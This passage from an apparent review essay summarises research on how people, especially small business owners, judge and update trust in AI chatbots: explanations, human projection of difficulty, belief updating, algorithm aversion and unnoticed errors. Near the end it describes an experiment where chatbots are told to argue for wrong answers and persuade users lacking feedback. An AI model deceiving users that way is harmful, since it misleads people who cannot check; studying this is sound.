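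With the matched wording, readers became better at recognising doubtful answers, but the answers they chose were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to readers' lack of independent knowledge. Someone who correctly suspects that answer A is wrong but knows nothing about options B, C and D can do little better than guess.

An owner who can't check an answer herself has one advantage over these participants, who had to pick from four options. She can ring her accountant, read the tax authority's page or put off the decision. So an accurate sense of doubt is useful to her if she can check elsewhere. If a solicitor would cost more than the contract is worth, doubt can still give her a reason not to sign, but it won't help her work out what the clause should say. The worst response to an answer she doubts is to replace it with her own hunch. The participants who did that would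 have done better to stick with the model's answer.

### Reasons that persuade

Chatbots now explain their answers at length, and many show a version of their reasoning. Explanations can help readers who understand them, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people from Prolific. Each saw facts about 20 people and judged whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also got an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation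 than with the prediction alone, but in the researchers' follow-up analysis much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and convinced fewer of them than the neutral ones, so exaggerated language seems to make some readers wary.

The closest study using a model that reasons at length before it answers is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Its 125 participants, all high school graduates, each judged answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, and half were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Each group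 of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The first conclusion fits the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. It doesn't fit the full reasoning as well, because readers who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation looks promising, but the study is too small to show that it works, since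 each percentage rests on about 100 judgements and could easily be ten points off in either direction.

When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers whose reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong. So confusion may be a better signal than satisfaction, at least for readers who know enough to notice an incoherent argument.

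Explanations may have part of their effect simply because they add text. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks, and that an empty placebo text also raised confidence. But language models stood in for human readers, so this is weak evidence. In the conversations studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the model's messages were about four times as long as those of human persuaders, and the advantage of telling the truth was clearest when the persuader was human. The experiment did not vary length separately, so length may not explain the difference.

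Unlike a model's reasons, its sources are something an owner can check without trusting the model. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from systems that search documents before replying, then compared the same pairs again with some kind of explanation added. Naming the source raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only on factual or technical questions, and people did not always trust the better answer more. A link to the tax authority's page is useful to an owner who opens it, but if she only notices the link, it just makes the answer look right.

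### Advice with no right answer

Many of the questions owners ask have no standard answer to check against. "Lower your prices" can be good advice for one café and ruinous for another. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how owners handle such advice. It reports a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them three times before the trial began. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and most made between about $15 and $340 a month in profit.

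Half of the 640 owners got an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, with instructions about Kenyan small businesses. It replied to each question with three to five suggestions, and an owner could type a number to learn more about one. The other half got a guide to running a business, so that both groups received some help. Otis and colleagues surveyed everyone four times over two months and combined revenue and profit into a single index. The guide had almost no effect, and only one owner mentioned it when describing changes to their business.

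On average, the adviser made no detectable difference, with estimates between −0.01 and 0.05 standard deviations depending on how the researchers treated extreme values. But that average combined opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses. Owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did about 8% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it. Those above the median did about 15% better, though this estimate was less certain and the true effect could have been zero. The difference in effect between the two groups, 0.27 standard deviations, is more certain, and the researchers had planned that comparison in advance. In the final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse.

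The researchers looked for the cause in the messages. Stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of questions on similar topics, and got similar advice. A program trained to predict an owner's group from their questions did no better than chance. But the two groups acted on different suggestions. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later account in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the examples of a cybercafé that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold sodas to waiting customers. The researchers conclude that the difference came from owners' judgement in telling good advice from bad.

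Random assignment shows that the adviser caused the split, but not that judgement was the reason, because nobody measured judgement. The researchers divided owners by past revenue and profit, and a business that earns more also tends to have more cash, a better location and customers with more to spend. An owner with savings can buy gaming accessories, while one without may only be able to afford the suggestion to cut prices, even if both judge the advice equally well. Timing could matter too, since advertising costs money immediately and may pay off after two months, when the surveys had ended. Otis and colleagues examined the owners' choices only after they saw the results, and they acknowledge that the harm might come from deeper differences in skills or capabilities.

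Judgement probably explains some of the split, since cash doesn't easily explain why weaker owners spent more on advertising, which also costs money. Steyvers and colleagues measured a different kind of judgement, which was whether readers could tell if a statement was true about a subject they didn't know. The Kenyan owners had to tell whether a sensible-sounding suggestion fitted their own business, and they could draw on knowledge of it that the model lacked, though some perhaps had more of this knowledge than others.

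To test whether judgement or money better explains who gains from the AI adviser, researchers could ask owners to rate suggestions for their own business, have experienced local advisers rate the same suggestions after a visit, and calculate each owner's AUC. Judgement would be the better explanation if owners with a high AUC gained even when they had little cash, and owners with a low AUC lost even when they had plenty. The test would also need a newer model, because GPT-4 had access only to what owners typed into WhatsApp, and a model that could read their accounts might make fewer generic suggestions.

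## How people generalise from one task to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the example of a business owner who might have a chatbot summarise her meeting notes and reply to clients' emails. If it summarises her notes well, she still has to decide whether to let it reply to clients. No published benchmark covers her emails, so she has to infer how well the model will handle them from the answers she has already seen.

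Vafa and colleagues call this kind of inference the "human generalization function". It takes a question, the model's answer to it and a new question, and gives the probability that a person would then assign to the model getting the new question right. The person's belief before seeing the answer is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. If owners choose jobs for a model in this way, its value to them depends both on how much it gets right and on whether their inferences lead them to the jobs it does well.

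### What one answer changes

To measure these inferences, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people on Prolific. For each of 15 pairs of questions, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from two benchmarks that together cover 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

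When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers to one question didn't change anyone's beliefs about the other. For example, people infer little about arithmetic ability from a correct answer about a television sitcom. To find pairs that did change beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and showed participants more of the pairs it picked. After several rounds, they had collected 18,972 judgements.

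People's inferences followed a pattern that software could learn. On question pairs held back for testing, BERT predicted whether a belief would change with an AUC of 0.81. A simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, so the content of the two questions mattered a good deal.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that beliefs would change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because BERT learned from pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the participants' own judgements showed the same imbalance. The imbalance also depended on how hard the questions looked. A right answer to a basic question about colour would do little for people's confidence in the model's chemistry, but a wrong answer would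 shake it.

Reacting more to errors than to correct answers can be sensible, because people who expect success learn more from a failure. Suppose an owner thinks a model is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 65% of the time. She then expects the next answer to be right with 80% probability. One right answer raises that to about 83%, and one wrong answer lowers it to about 69%.

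### When the better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues give a small example of how a better model can serve people worse. Model A gets every arithmetic question right and everything else wrong. Model B gets every arithmetic question right and can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. Model B is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees that A can only do arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic, while a user who sees B solve multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

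Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind, and a right answer is worth £2 and a wrong one costs £40, as in the earlier email example. Model A earns £20. Model B gets 20 right and 10 wrong, so it loses £360. If a wrong answer cost only 50p, B would earn £35 and be the better choice. So the extra ability does harm only when it leads people to ask questions the model gets wrong and those errors are expensive.

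The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. For 500 pairs of questions, they used BERT to estimate how confident people would be that a model would get the second question right after seeing its answer to the first, then checked whether it did. A model scored well if people would have been confident about its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. The researchers repeated the scoring for users who need different levels of confidence before they use an answer. Right and wrong answers count equally at a 50% threshold, but a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one at 99%.

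| Threshold for use | GPT-4 | Alpaca 7B | GPT-4's place among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 | First |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | First |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 | Joint fifth |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 | Last |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high, but the effect is small. At a 99% threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on how much people would, on average, have doubted it on the questions it got wrong. That doubt was a little under 40% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and the gap between them, about one point over 500 pairs, could be chance. It may be more worrying that people would have given every model, good or bad, a better than even chance on questions it failed.

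Some of these failures involved questions that people would think were almost identical. Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions during a match, then got a very similarly worded puzzle wrong. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at plain arithmetic. In each case, seeing the correct answer had made participants think the model was more likely to get the other question right.

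Someone who explains a tax rule well can usually apply it to an invoice, but a good explanation from a language model is weaker evidence that it can apply the rule. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of survey participants, describes models that define a concept such as metaphor correctly but can't pick out examples of it.

### Projecting human difficulty

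Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise as they do because they judge AI with the same mental model they use for other people. In this "ability model", each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a single level of difficulty. More able people do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

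Judging how well someone will do one task from how well they did another works fairly well for a job applicant or a pupil. It goes wrong when people apply it to AI and use human difficulty as the measure, a habit Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. In their model, projection can be partial, so the difficulty a person perceives for the AI is a weighted average of the task's difficulty for people and its true difficulty for the AI.

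One study used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school exams and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults on Prolific who got it wrong. People got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those nearly everybody could do to those hardly anybody could.

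In the prediction experiment, participants first tried the problems themselves. Then 222 of them estimated how likely a randomly chosen person was to solve each problem, and 911 did the same for ChatGPT. Estimates for a person fell from about 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% to 65%, although its actual accuracy was about the same at every level of difficulty. Participants therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

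Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one result and asked them to revise an estimate for a different, hard problem. They found that seeing ChatGPT solve a very hard problem raised confidence by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered confidence by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Neither difference was justified, because a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

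Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a mistake. For someone who knows nothing about how a model works, how hard a task is for humans is a reasonable starting point. Learning about each task separately would avoid the error but take much longer. Participants may have seen ChatGPT as a very able person. Their estimates for it closely matched those that the most optimistic tenth of the other group gave for a human.

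### One ability for every subject

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied how people generalise between subjects. They asked 203 American workers on an online job platform to answer sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12, participants guessed their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy in each subject matched that of the human partners, so accurate guesses would have been similar for both kinds of partner.

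Participants who never learned their partner's results expected an AI partner to beat them by 3 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Even those who saw the true scores after every set expected the AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's. They noticed that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but underestimated the differences.

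This seems to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that most answers don't affect beliefs about other questions. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, since their participants saw one answer and those in the trivia study saw scores for 12 questions at a time. People probably treat one answer about art as evidence only about art, but begin to treat a bad score on a dozen art questions as evidence about the AI in general.

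A business owner who knows that her accountant is bad with computers doesn't think less of his tax advice. But if she expects a chatbot to be equally good at everything, she may decide whether to trust it with tax questions based on how well it wrote an advertisement.

### All or nothing

Projection matters most when an owner divides work between people and AI. Dreyfuss and Raux built an experiment around two kinds of mathematics problem. People got 78% of the easy kind right and 23% of the hard kind. The AI got 66% of both. With ten problems of each kind, the expected number of successes is:

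| Who does the work | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Some firms assume that a single level of ability explains the AI's results on every task, as it would a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a firm will never settle on giving the AI the hard problems and people the easy ones, however many results it sees. Suppose the owner starts with that split. The AI gets 66% of the hard problems right where people get 23%, so she concludes that it is much more capable than people. She assumes that it must therefore be better at everything, and gives it the easy problems too. It gets 66% of those right where people get 78%, which ought to make her give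 them back to people. But she judges the AI on both results together, and its 43-point lead on the hard problems outweighs its 12-point deficit on the easy ones. She still rates it above people and keeps giving it all the problems.

If she starts with the easy problems, the same reasoning leads her to underestimate the AI. It does worse than people on them, so she concludes that it is less able and stops using it. She never finds out that it would have almost tripled her success on the hard problems, because she no longer sees any of its work. Giving the AI no tasks is always a stable choice in this model, since she then gets no evidence against that choice. Dreyfuss and Raux also find that when AI improves over time, a firm that projects human difficulty onto it adopts it too late, then gives it too many tasks.

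Real people don't project fully. Participants in the experiment made 60 decisions about who should get a problem, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then divided 20 final problems. Even when the AI looked human, 55% chose the best split. The machine shop owner whose comment Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues collected also split the work, using AI only for the simpler jobs.

But projection could also lead a cautious owner to the machine shop's arrangement, because the owner would expect AI to handle what people find easy. On the numbers above, giving the AI only the easy work is the worst of the four choices. The shop's owner may well be right, because a bad part costs far more than a clumsy email, but giving the AI the simple jobs and people the hard ones is a good rule only if the AI does well on the jobs people find simple.

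### A name and a typing effect

Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto an AI that seemed less like a person. They told 59 participants about "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 read about a "black box", described without any hint of a person. Both groups saw the same kinds of problems and the same success rates.

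At the end, 34% of participants gave the AI everything with Morgan, compared with 15% with the black box. The share choosing the best split rose from 55% with Morgan to 73% with the black box. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which would reduce full adoption whether or not they projected less. But the difference remained about as large after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

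The groups were small, and 34% against 15% is about 20 people against 9. In an earlier run of the experiment, on 309 people, full adoption also fell, but the share choosing the best split did not rise. The researchers concluded that participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" level for the second group. The fall in full adoption therefore has better support than the improvement in choices.

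Describing AI in human terms may matter less than giving it a human manner. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans read articles about AI, some edited to remove phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference to their views on safety, jobs or who is to blame for harm, although articles about catastrophic risks did shift opinions. Participants didn't predict an AI's performance or give it work, so the result doesn't contradict the one about Morgan. It does suggest that an owner's habit of saying the chatbot "thinks" won't do much harm by itself.

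### Mistakes no person would make

People also judge AI by the kind of mistake it makes. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the American parenting site ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library that people have checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a question the parent didn't ask. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake and would hardly make the second.

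The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, users asked the same thing in different words, and other parents rated the two answers equally useless, but one answer's mistake was much more understandable than the other's. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half saw the understandable mistakes and half saw the strange ones.

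Parents' confidence in the chatbot fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. Given a choice between links to the chatbot and a library of articles, 39% chose the chatbot after strange mistakes and 49% after understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% used the chatbot after strange mistakes (roughly 6 people) and 3.3% after understandable ones (roughly 15). The link-choice result is more reliable because so few people used the chatbot.

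It would be alarming if a new employee answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food. When the chatbot Dewey did this, it had only matched the question to the wrong answer, and most of its answers were good. A business owner who loses trust in a model over such a mistake may even be reacting to the wrong kind of error, because ridiculous mistakes are easy to catch. She will delete the baby food reply, but she may send a customer one that gives last year's price for the right product. If she loses trust after the first kind of mistake but not the second, she is reacting most to the errors she is most likely to catch.

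### Experts and personal taste

Skilled professionals also misjudge which tasks a language model can do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants access to GPT-4, which did well on some tasks and badly on others that looked similar. They called this pattern a "jagged technological frontier". Consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its ability could do worse than those without it. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a net loss of productivity when the consultants misjudged whether GPT-4 could do a task. A small business owner working outside her own trade has less knowledge to judge by than a consultant, though she may also use AI less readily.

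When a decision has no right answer, people seem to predict a language model's choice from their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as between a safe reward and a risky one, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Average predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also expected it to choose as they had. Participants with more experience of AI predicted no better. A cautious café owner may therefore assume that a chatbot's advice on a loan is cautious too.

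He and colleagues show why improving the AI can make such a user worse off. In their model, the loss from handing over a decision grows with the square of the gap between the AI's choice and what people would want, so someone who perceives only half the gap perceives a quarter of the loss. Suppose the true loss is £16 and making the decision herself would take £3 worth of the owner's time. She thinks the loss is £4, so she makes the decision herself. If a better model halves the true loss to £8, she thinks it is £2, hands the decision over and loses £8 instead of £3. As with the two calculus models, the AI has improved, but not enough for the work she now hands over.

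### Does the gap persist in 2026?

The AI systems in most of these experiments are old. The trivia study dates from January 2023, the mathematics experiments used GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the study by Vafa and colleagues was GPT-4. If the tasks that are hard for current models were the same ones that are hard for people, projecting human difficulty onto models would no longer mislead anyone.

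*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared how difficult 100 puzzles of five types were for people on Prolific and for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The puzzles were easy enough for everyone to solve, so the researchers measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within one type of puzzle, people and models largely agreed on which were harder, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. Across all five types, the correlation was negative, between −0.3 and −0.5. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

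Studies that measure errors rather than effort have found something similar. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on routine tasks that economists use in experiments. The models got every addition right but had trouble counting zeros, which people find less demanding than addition. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that can read images, models did relatively better on fractions and children on addition. Across whole tasks, the better models had difficulties more like people's, but the resemblance was still much weaker than that between different groups of people.

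Problems that people find hard are no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that accuracy generally rose with the number of people who had solved a puzzle. But GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed.

When the models of late 2026 fail, the task often involves pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. The tasks include counting objects, reading handwriting and interpreting charts, all of which come up in a small firm's stockroom or accounts.

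Better models also change how work is best divided. If the AI in the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux had got 97% of both kinds of problem right, giving it all 20 problems would have produced 19.4 successes on average, and an owner who projects would have made the right choice by accident. Projection leads her to a worse decision only where people still do better than the model, or where an odd mistake puts her off a model that outperforms them.

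What a business owner learns about one model's strengths may also hold for another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the systems it tested differed in overall ability but had much the same strengths and weaknesses. Language and general knowledge were among their strongest areas, while planning actions and tracking objects out of sight were among their weakest.

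The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that an owner's sense of difficulty is more useful for comparing versions of the same task than for comparing different tasks. If a chatbot summarises a two-page contract well, a twenty-page one is probably still harder for it, as it would be for her. But her sense that reading contracts is harder than counting the boxes in a photograph of the stockroom doesn't help her much in deciding which of the two jobs to check.

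## How beliefs change with repeated use

An owner who uses a chatbot every day keeps getting new evidence about its reliability. How much this evidence improves her estimate depends on her initial belief, how much each answer changes that belief, and how many of the model's errors she discovers.

### The belief people bring

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 American adults on Prolific how likely an AI assistant was to get its next answer right, before they had seen it answer anything. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation was associated with an estimate about 8 percentage points higher. Each extra point of self-rated AI literacy, or knowledge of what AI is and how it works, was associated with an estimate only about 2 percentage points higher.

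Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, seem to have found the opposite. In one of their seven studies, 1,006 Americans chosen to resemble the national population took a 25-question test about AI, then said whether they would rather have a person or an AI do five jobs, including designing a business plan and training new employees. People who got ten more questions right leaned about one point further towards the person on a seven-point scale. Those with lower scores were also more likely to agree that AI seemed magical, and Tully and colleagues think this attracts them to it.

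The two results mostly concern different things, wanting to use a tool and expecting it to be right. Tully and colleagues measured both in a study of 1,000 people. Those who knew less about AI were slightly keener on AI products but rated AI as less capable at tasks such as writing a news article or driving a car. That agrees with Biswas and colleagues, whose more literate participants also expected more. The literacy measures differ too. Biswas and colleagues asked people to rate their own abilities, so someone who overrates her knowledge would count as literate in their study but might fail the test Tully and colleagues used.

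The kind of task also matters. Low scorers were keener to use AI for work that seems to need human qualities, such as humour or feeling, but when Tully and colleagues asked about work that calls for logic or calculation, high scorers were keener. An owner who knows little about AI may therefore be happy for a chatbot to write an apology to a customer but reluctant to let it work on the accounts, regardless of how well it does either job. Neither team recruited business owners in particular or assigned people to learn about AI, so the results can't show how a training course would change an owner's expectations.

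### How far ten answers should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how much a belief should change with new evidence. For a run of answers that are each right or wrong, it reduces to a simple formula:

posterior = (S × prior + successes) / (S + trials)

S is the strength of an owner's prior belief, expressed as a number of answers. An owner who starts out believing that a model is right 80% of the time, with an S of 10, is as sure as if she had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. If she then sees ten more and only five are right, her new belief should be (8 + 5) / 20, or 65%. An owner who moves only half as far would end up at 72.5%.

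If her S were 100 instead, the same ten answers should take her only from 80% to about 77%. Slow change is therefore reasonable in a person with long experience, and a researcher needs to know S before calling it a mistake. Biswas and colleagues estimated S by asking people what they would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the formula, the two replies differ by 1 / (S + 1). Someone at 80% who would go up to 82% or down to 73% has a difference of 9 points, so their S is about 10.

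Each of the 240 participants then completed ten trials in each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200 trials. They looked for grammatical errors in sentences, planned a day's travel and answered questions about photographs. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and again estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

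Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. Because the researchers had calculated S from participants' own replies, this means participants reacted about half as strongly as they had said they would. Some replies were inconsistent, so the researchers either substituted an assumed S or dropped the case, but the result stayed between 47% and 52% either way.

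Ten trials are too few to show how beliefs change over longer use. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time and the owner with a prior of 80% counts every answer as half an answer. After 200 uses, she believes it is right about 53% of the time, close to what the formula gives. If she instead always stops halfway between her first belief and the one the formula gives, her estimate is still about 66%. Counting answers at half weight therefore hardly matters to someone who uses a chatbot every day, but stopping halfway keeps her estimate too high however long she uses it.

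### From one job to the next

Participants also carried their beliefs over to the next task. A person who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than someone else's began the next 3 to 4 points higher. So an owner who rates a chatbot at 95% on emails might start 9 to 12 points higher on tax questions than an owner who rates it at 65% on emails.

Biswas and colleagues count this as a departure from rational updating, because they had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. But participants didn't know that, and a person who doesn't know how a tool's abilities are related has some reason to expect one that does well on one task to do well on the next. Temperament probably contributes too, since a trusting person will give high estimates both times without carrying anything over. It can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and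 when they left people's stated beliefs out of the calculation, the AI's actual record in the previous task predicted the next starting belief. This fits the trivia study described earlier, in which people expected an AI to be about equally good at every subject.

### Reports that stay put

The same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, reanalyzed the individual reports behind the average in *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026). Of these reports, 67.3% were identical before and after the trial, and another 9% moved by less than five points. The reports that did move changed by about 95% of the amount the formula required.

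An unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief, so these results don't establish that people ignore most of what they see and occasionally learn from it properly. With a prior of 80% and an S of 10, one right answer should raise the belief to 81.8%. Someone who thinks in steps of five will leave the slider at 80, perhaps several times in a row, while her belief shifts a little each time. Participants also answered the same question after each of 30 trials, and bored people tend to repeat their answers. The 95% figure probably also overstates how well people learned when they did change their reports, because it excludes every trial on which the evidence called for a change but the report stayed the same.

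Some of the inertia is probably real, though. Biswas and colleagues compared people who never changed their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials with everyone else. Both groups began roughly 30 points from the true accuracy. By the end of a task, the others had narrowed the gap to 21 points, while those who never changed their estimate were still about 30 points off. Rounding to the nearest five can't explain an error that large, so these people either didn't learn or didn't bother to report what they had learned.

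Owners don't report their beliefs after each email, so what matters is how they act next. The best-known experiments found a much sharper reaction in people's behavior than in their reported beliefs.

### After a visible mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants played a business-school admissions officer and predicted what percentile of their class past applicants had reached. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time, some made their own forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then bet on either the model or themselves for ten forecasts, earning a dollar for each one that came close.

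The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger in the admissions task and almost twice as large in a task about air travel. But people who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in every study that tested this, from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale in the first one. Watching a human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one study.

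A small change in belief can reverse a choice. This partly explains why some people barely shift their estimates after an error while others abandon a better forecaster, since Dietvorst and colleagues measured a choice. In the earlier email example, an owner should send drafts unread if she thinks more than 97.5% are right. If she believes 98% are right, with an S of 100, finding one error should lower her estimate to 97.0%, which is enough for her to start checking every email. In the forecasting studies, people also had to choose once for all ten forecasts, whereas the participants of Biswas and colleagues could choose again on every trial.

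People in the forecasting studies may also have learned something true about the model. The researchers had told them it was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", but then they saw it miss by an average of 23 percentiles in a class ranking. Anyone who had expected it to come within ten was right to lose confidence in it. But switching to their own forecasts was a mistake, because those missed by about 27. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so people apparently have to see a model as better than the alternative before they will let it decide.

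In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can modify it, even slightly. An owner who edits a chatbot's draft before it goes out has far more control than the forecasters had, so her reaction to a clumsy paragraph is probably closer to the gentle updating in the three-task experiment. The sharper reaction is more likely with software that sets prices or answers customers on its own, where her only option may be to switch it off.

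### Errors nobody notices

In all these studies people found out when the AI was wrong because the researchers showed them. Owners seldom get the correct answer alongside the model's. An owner who misses an error counts it as a success, so the accuracy she sees is:

seen accuracy = 1 − (1 − true accuracy) × share of errors noticed

A model that is right 90% of the time looks 97% accurate to someone who notices 30% of its errors. The share she notices depends on how well she knows the subject. Here are three jobs with invented but plausible figures:

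| Job | True accuracy | Errors she notices | Accuracy she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about her own products | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Replies to customers | 90% | 30% | 97% |
| Questions about employment law | 80% | 5% | 99% |

The model seems best to her at employment law, where it performs worst, because she knows least about that subject. If an employment-law answer had the same gains and costs as the email, she would use it without reading it and lose an average of £6.40 each time.

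More experience doesn't correct an owner's belief when the accuracy she sees is higher than the model's true accuracy. With a prior of 80%, a prior weight S of 10 and a seen accuracy of 97%, her belief after 200 replies to customers should be about 96%. Although she has followed the formula exactly, her belief is further from the true 90% than that of somebody who has used the model for an afternoon.

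*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested what happens when people get no feedback on whether a chatbot is right. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told some chatbots always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbots arguing for right answers persuaded them 67% of the time and those arguing for wrong answers 21%. When participants didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they couldn't tell which chatbots were always right and which were always wrong.

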